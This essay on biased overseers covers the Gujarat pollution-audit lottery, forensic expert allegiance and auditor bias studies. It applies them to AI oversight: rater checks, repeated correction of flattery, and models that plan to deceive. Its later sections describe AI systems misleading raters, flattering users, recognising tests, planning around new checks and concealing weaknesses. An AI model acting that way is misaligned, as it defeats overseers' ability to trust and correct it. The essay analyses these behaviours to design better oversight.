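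The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, and the researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and the plant could not refuse. A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings.

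In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

College staff also took repeat measurements at some plants that had kept the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, and 73% of their readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the repeat measurements, only 19% were in that range and 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 56% of the repeat readings met the legal limits, 29 percentage points lower than in the auditors' reports.

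The new system reduced this gap by 23 points, or about 80%, but some false reporting continued. For airborne particles, 39% of the auditors' readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audit, pollution at plants under the new system was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group, mostly because they released less water pollution. A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

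The improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's focus on extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. A plant just over the limit therefore had little reason to pollute less, even when its reports were accurate.

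### How much did the lottery contribute?

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from ending the plants' choice of auditor, because the researchers introduced all the measures together. They had too few plants to test each measure separately, and they expected the measures to depend on each other. Higher pay alone would have left plants free to shop for a lenient auditor. Repeat measurements alone would have left auditors with a reason to seek a reputation for leniency. Assigning auditors by lottery alone would not have helped if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking readings.

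Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. When the researchers compared each firm with itself, its reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show a reading within the limit under the new system. Without this adjustment, the difference was 15 points. A sincere but lenient auditor would report much the same under either system, so the package seems to have worked mainly by changing what auditors did, rather than by replacing lenient auditors with strict ones.

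This evidence has two weaknesses. First, when the researchers also subtracted the repeat measurements, to allow for real differences in pollution, the comparison within firms became too imprecise to rule out that there was no effect. Second, an audit firm can employ several teams, and it might have sent its more accommodating team to paying clients, as Chinese audit firms sometimes changed the partner for an unhappy client. A comparison of whole firms would miss this.

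The bonuses probably helped too. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling during the first year, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group when the bonuses began. But the bonuses were not randomly assigned, so something else may have changed at the same time.

### Experts who lean towards their own side

A random draw prevents a party from choosing a sympathetic overseer, but it can't stop the overseer from becoming sympathetic afterwards. In the simulations of industry funding, random grants partly counteracted the bias because the simulated scientists never tried to please anybody, but real experts may.

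In American court cases about sex offenders, experts for the prosecution tend to give higher risk scores than experts for the defence. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, ask whether lawyers find experts who already hold convenient views or whether experts change their opinions after they are hired. Court records can't easily separate these explanations, so the two psychologists and their colleagues ran an experiment.

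Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) invited forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to a free training course in return for later scoring case files for pay. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* reports results for 108 of these experts. The researchers randomly assigned each expert to the prosecution or the defence, and a lawyer who claimed to represent that side spoke to the expert for about 15 minutes. All the experts then scored the same offenders.

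The experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave higher scores. The average gap on a psychopathy checklist was about three points, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Ordinary disagreement should have produced such a gap in under 3%.

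The experts probably did not all favor their own side equally. If working for a side had shifted every expert's scores by the same amount, and the scores had otherwise varied as usual, a three-point average gap would have produced a six-point gap in only about 17% of pairs. The other six-point gaps may come from a minority of experts who strongly favored their side, or from experts who scored less consistently than usual. The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* reports that some experts showed no bias.

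Lawyers' choice of experts and experts' loyalty to the side that hires them can both bias a score, and the two biases can add up. Suppose honest scores for one offender have a standard deviation of 2 points, a prosecutor knows which of five experts will score highest and hires that one, and working for the prosecution adds 1.5 points. The prosecutor's expert will score the offender 3.8 points too high on average, with 2.3 points coming from the choice of expert and 1.5 from loyalty. Making each side draw its expert by lot would remove only the 2.3 points, while letting lawyers choose but having an intermediary hide from the expert which side is paying would remove only the 1.5.

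The Gujarat lottery did more than this because it also changed whom the auditors depended on. The plant no longer paid them and could not dismiss them. The forensic experts still believed they worked for one side.

Clearer scoring rules may also help. Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges* reports that the difference between the sides was smaller on a more structured test, which leaves less to judgement. But experts can still choose how to present a structured score. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* describes a survey of 109 evaluators, in which those who usually worked for the defence preferred methods that made the risk look as low as possible. Selection could again be the reason, since defence lawyers may hire experts who already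 report scores this way.

### Auditors who believe their own estimates

Experiments on auditors suggest that accommodation is often unconscious. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave professional auditors from a large American firm five difficult accounting cases. They asked half to imagine that the company in each case had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the second.

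The gap is modest, and there was no statistically significant difference on a related measure, how favourably the auditors valued items in the accounts. But the setting was unusually likely to discourage bias. Nobody had actually hired the auditors, the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had closed after its criminal conviction.

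Moore and colleagues then tested whether people could drop their bias when they were paid to be accurate. Volunteers advised either the buyer or the seller of a fictional company. Afterwards they gave the experimenter a private estimate of its value, and earned an extra $3 if it was close to a neutral panel's estimate, which was $14 million. On average, the sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million.

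Changing how the advisers were paid for their advice made no significant difference to these private estimates. Even advisers on a fixed fee gave estimates that favoured their clients. The advisers knew their role had influenced them but greatly underestimated how much. In a second version of the experiment, 57% of advisers bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the panel's, and only 25% were right.

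These advisers had already argued for one side in public, so some may have given a matching private estimate to stay consistent. Unlike real auditors, they didn't risk a lawsuit or a ruined career. Still, the results fit the theory of "moral seduction", that conflicts of interest often compromise professionals without their noticing (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006, *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*).

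A penalty for dishonesty gives an auditor no reason to change an opinion he believes is honest. Disclosing a conflict of interest may not help either. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argue, according to Management And Accounting Web's summary of their article, that investors can't correct accurately for a conflict they have read about, and that disclosure might make an auditor more biased. Moore and colleagues conclude that removing the allegiance may be the only way to remove the conflict.

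Paying for accuracy seems to have worked in Gujarat but failed in the laboratory. This is probably because an auditor who invents a pollution reading knows he hasn't measured it, and can earn the bonus by measuring it. The advisers had no comparable way to find the right answer and sincerely believed their estimates. The bonus in Gujarat was also a large part of an auditor's income. So the same payment can correct someone who knowingly misreports but do little for someone whose bias is unconscious.

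### What each remedy can reach

The table applies this reasoning to the three causes. The last column includes manipulation by an AI system, which none of these experiments tested.

| Remedy | Somebody selects lenient overseers | Overseers accommodate | The party under oversight deliberately manipulates overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw overseers by lot | Removes the choice | Leaves any loyalty that develops afterwards | Makes it harder to prepare for a particular overseer |
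| Pay overseers from a central fund and forbid dismissal | Works only if the party can't choose them in the first place | Removes the fear of losing a client, but not personal loyalty | Little effect |
| Hide from overseers whose work they are judging | Little effect if someone else picks them by their record | Removes the reason to favour one party | Little effect, because the work itself can still mislead |
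| Compare verdicts with known answers | Identifies lenient overseers | Identifies leniency, including the unconscious kind | Exposes false claims, unless the party can tell which cases have known answers |
| Reward accuracy or punish errors | Makes leniency costly, if overseers can recognise their own | Works best on overseers who know they are being lenient | Punishing overseers does little if they were honestly fooled |
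| Keep honest records of the party's reasoning and actions | Little effect | Little effect | Can reveal a plan to mislead |

An outside evaluator of an AI developer may need several of these protections. Under the Illinois law, developers will choose their own auditors. OpenAI likewise chose the four organisations that began embedded assessments in November 2026, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six inside the company for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but cannot ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

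That rule limits interference with the results, but it doesn't address the choice of evaluator or any loyalty that develops over four months of working together. If a 15-minute talk can influence trained experts, it would be sensible to have people with no connection to the company repeat a random sample of an embedded team's judgements, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

### Checks on raters and models

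When training on human approval, a developer can mix in questions whose correct answers it already knows. The developer can use these questions to identify raters who are too lenient, including those who don't realize it. It can also base the reward directly on the known answers. When researchers trained models on correct labels instead of imitated human judgements, the models misled raters far less.

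Known answers are expensive, so a developer may have them for only a fraction of questions. Let q be that fraction, g the extra reward a misleading answer gets from raters on an ordinary question, and L the reward it loses on a question with a known answer. Training makes misleading answers rarer if

(1 − q)g < qL.

In Gujarat, the colleges repeated one reading in five. If the developer has known answers for the same share of questions, the loss has to be more than four times the gain. Flattery's advantage in the earlier example was 0.1, so a loss of more than 0.4 is enough.

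A deliberate manipulator that cared only about average reward would make the same calculation, so the formula applies with or without intent, provided the model can't tell which questions the developer knows the answers to. If it can, it may answer those accurately and mislead raters on the rest. Training could produce this pattern without a plan, just as it produced a chatbot that encouraged only the users who were likely to approve. Questions with known answers should therefore look like all the others, much as the repeat measurements in Gujarat came without warning.

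Varied raters help when they make different mistakes. Suppose each of nine raters approves a wrong answer 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority will approve it only about 10% of the time. If the same answers fool all nine, the majority does no better than one rater, and training will make those answers more common. A developer would gain more from adding one rater with different knowledge than ten with the same background.

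Blinding raters removes particular reasons for leniency. If they don't know which answer came from the company's new model, they can't favour it out of loyalty. Hiding the user's opinion keeps them from rewarding an answer for agreeing with it, though this may also remove information they need to judge the answer. Neither measure stops raters from approving a false answer that looks true.

According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three*, OpenAI's training guidelines, published in September 2026, recommended that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. Rewarding reasoning that looks good could teach a model to hide the thoughts that would reveal a plan to mislead.

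### Can correction keep up with an unintended bias?

One hopeful argument is that developers can keep correcting a bias nobody intended. A habit of flattery involves no plan to evade new checks, so developers can find a problem, change the reward, train again, and repeat when another problem appears. OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update gives this argument some support, because the company could reduce the flattery once it noticed it.

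Training can get around a check without a plan. Some misleading answers will pass the check by accident, and further training makes those answers more common. For example, the booking chatbot began to discourage travel after researchers filtered out its lies.

Extending the earlier flattery example shows when each side is right. Flattery started at 10% of answers, and one round of training multiplied its odds by 7.4, raising it to 45%. Suppose developers add a check that eliminates nine-tenths of the flattering answers. The same round of training would then leave flattery at about 7.6% of answers.

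If the developers keep training with the same check, starting each round from the previous model, the check gives no further benefit because the remaining flattery is the kind it misses. The odds of flattery then rise 7.4-fold every round. Flattery reaches 38% after the second round and 82% after the third.

But suppose that the developers add a new check in each round, and that each one eliminates nine-tenths of whatever flattery is left. Flattery then falls to 4.3% after three rounds. If each new check eliminates only eight-tenths, it rises to 26% after three rounds and 44% after five. In general, if m is the share of the remaining flattery that each new check misses, correction keeps up only when

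m × exp(r/β) < 1,

where r is again the reward advantage of flattery and β the weight of the penalty. In this example, each new check has to catch at least 86.5% of what all the earlier checks missed.

The hopeful view therefore requires both that the model has no plan and that developers find new kinds of misleading answer faster than training spreads them. This may get harder with each round because developers find the easy cases first. But training can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes produces, so if the model has few ways to mislead, developers may eventually run out of problems to fix. They can also reduce r by paying for better raters, or increase β so that each round changes the model less.

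Measuring m over many rounds could settle the dispute. Researchers would train a model, add a check for the misleading answers they found, and train it again. They would also keep a separate set of questions with reliable answers and never use it to reward the model, change the training or choose between versions, because any of these uses would select for models that pass this test too.

If the hopeful view is right, errors on the separate questions should fall from round to round, and new checks should keep catching most of the errors that remain. If the reply is right, the model would keep looking better on the checks used in training while its hidden errors stopped falling or grew. The surviving errors would also become harder to spot, even for reviewers with plenty of time. The studies described earlier compare models before and after training or add one filter, so they don't show whether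 repeated correction eventually works.

### What a plan to deceive would add

A system that intends to mislead its overseer and learns about a new check in advance can look for a way around it without waiting for training to favour an answer that passes. It may succeed on the first attempt, so the share of misleading answers that the check misses could rise as soon as the system hears about it. The agents in the Hugging Face attack even prepared for a check that did not exist. A separate test would also be less reliable, because the system might recognise it and behave well until it was over.

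Developers also have to protect the evidence. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend storing records of agents' activity so that nobody can alter them afterwards. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the test environment. These attempts can find weaknesses that ordinary training would reach only by chance, though a model that wanted to keep a weakness for later might not report it.

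Intent can also make a system easier to correct. The Gujarat auditors knew that one reading in five would be measured again, and could become more careful before anyone caught them. A reward-seeking model might likewise become honest once it believed that its grader checked for honesty, as the late version of o3 mostly did. A model that was dishonest out of habit would stay dishonest until training changed it. But the reward-seeker's honesty would last only as long as it expected the check, so developers would need to keep checking even after a long period of good behavior.

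Developers can use this difference to find out which problem they have. They can tell only one of two copies of a model about a new check, then compare the copies before either earns any reward under it. If the informed copy misleads its overseer less where it expects the check to apply and more elsewhere, it is probably planning around the check. If both copies behave alike, a habit is more likely, unless the informed copy suspects that the comparison is a test.
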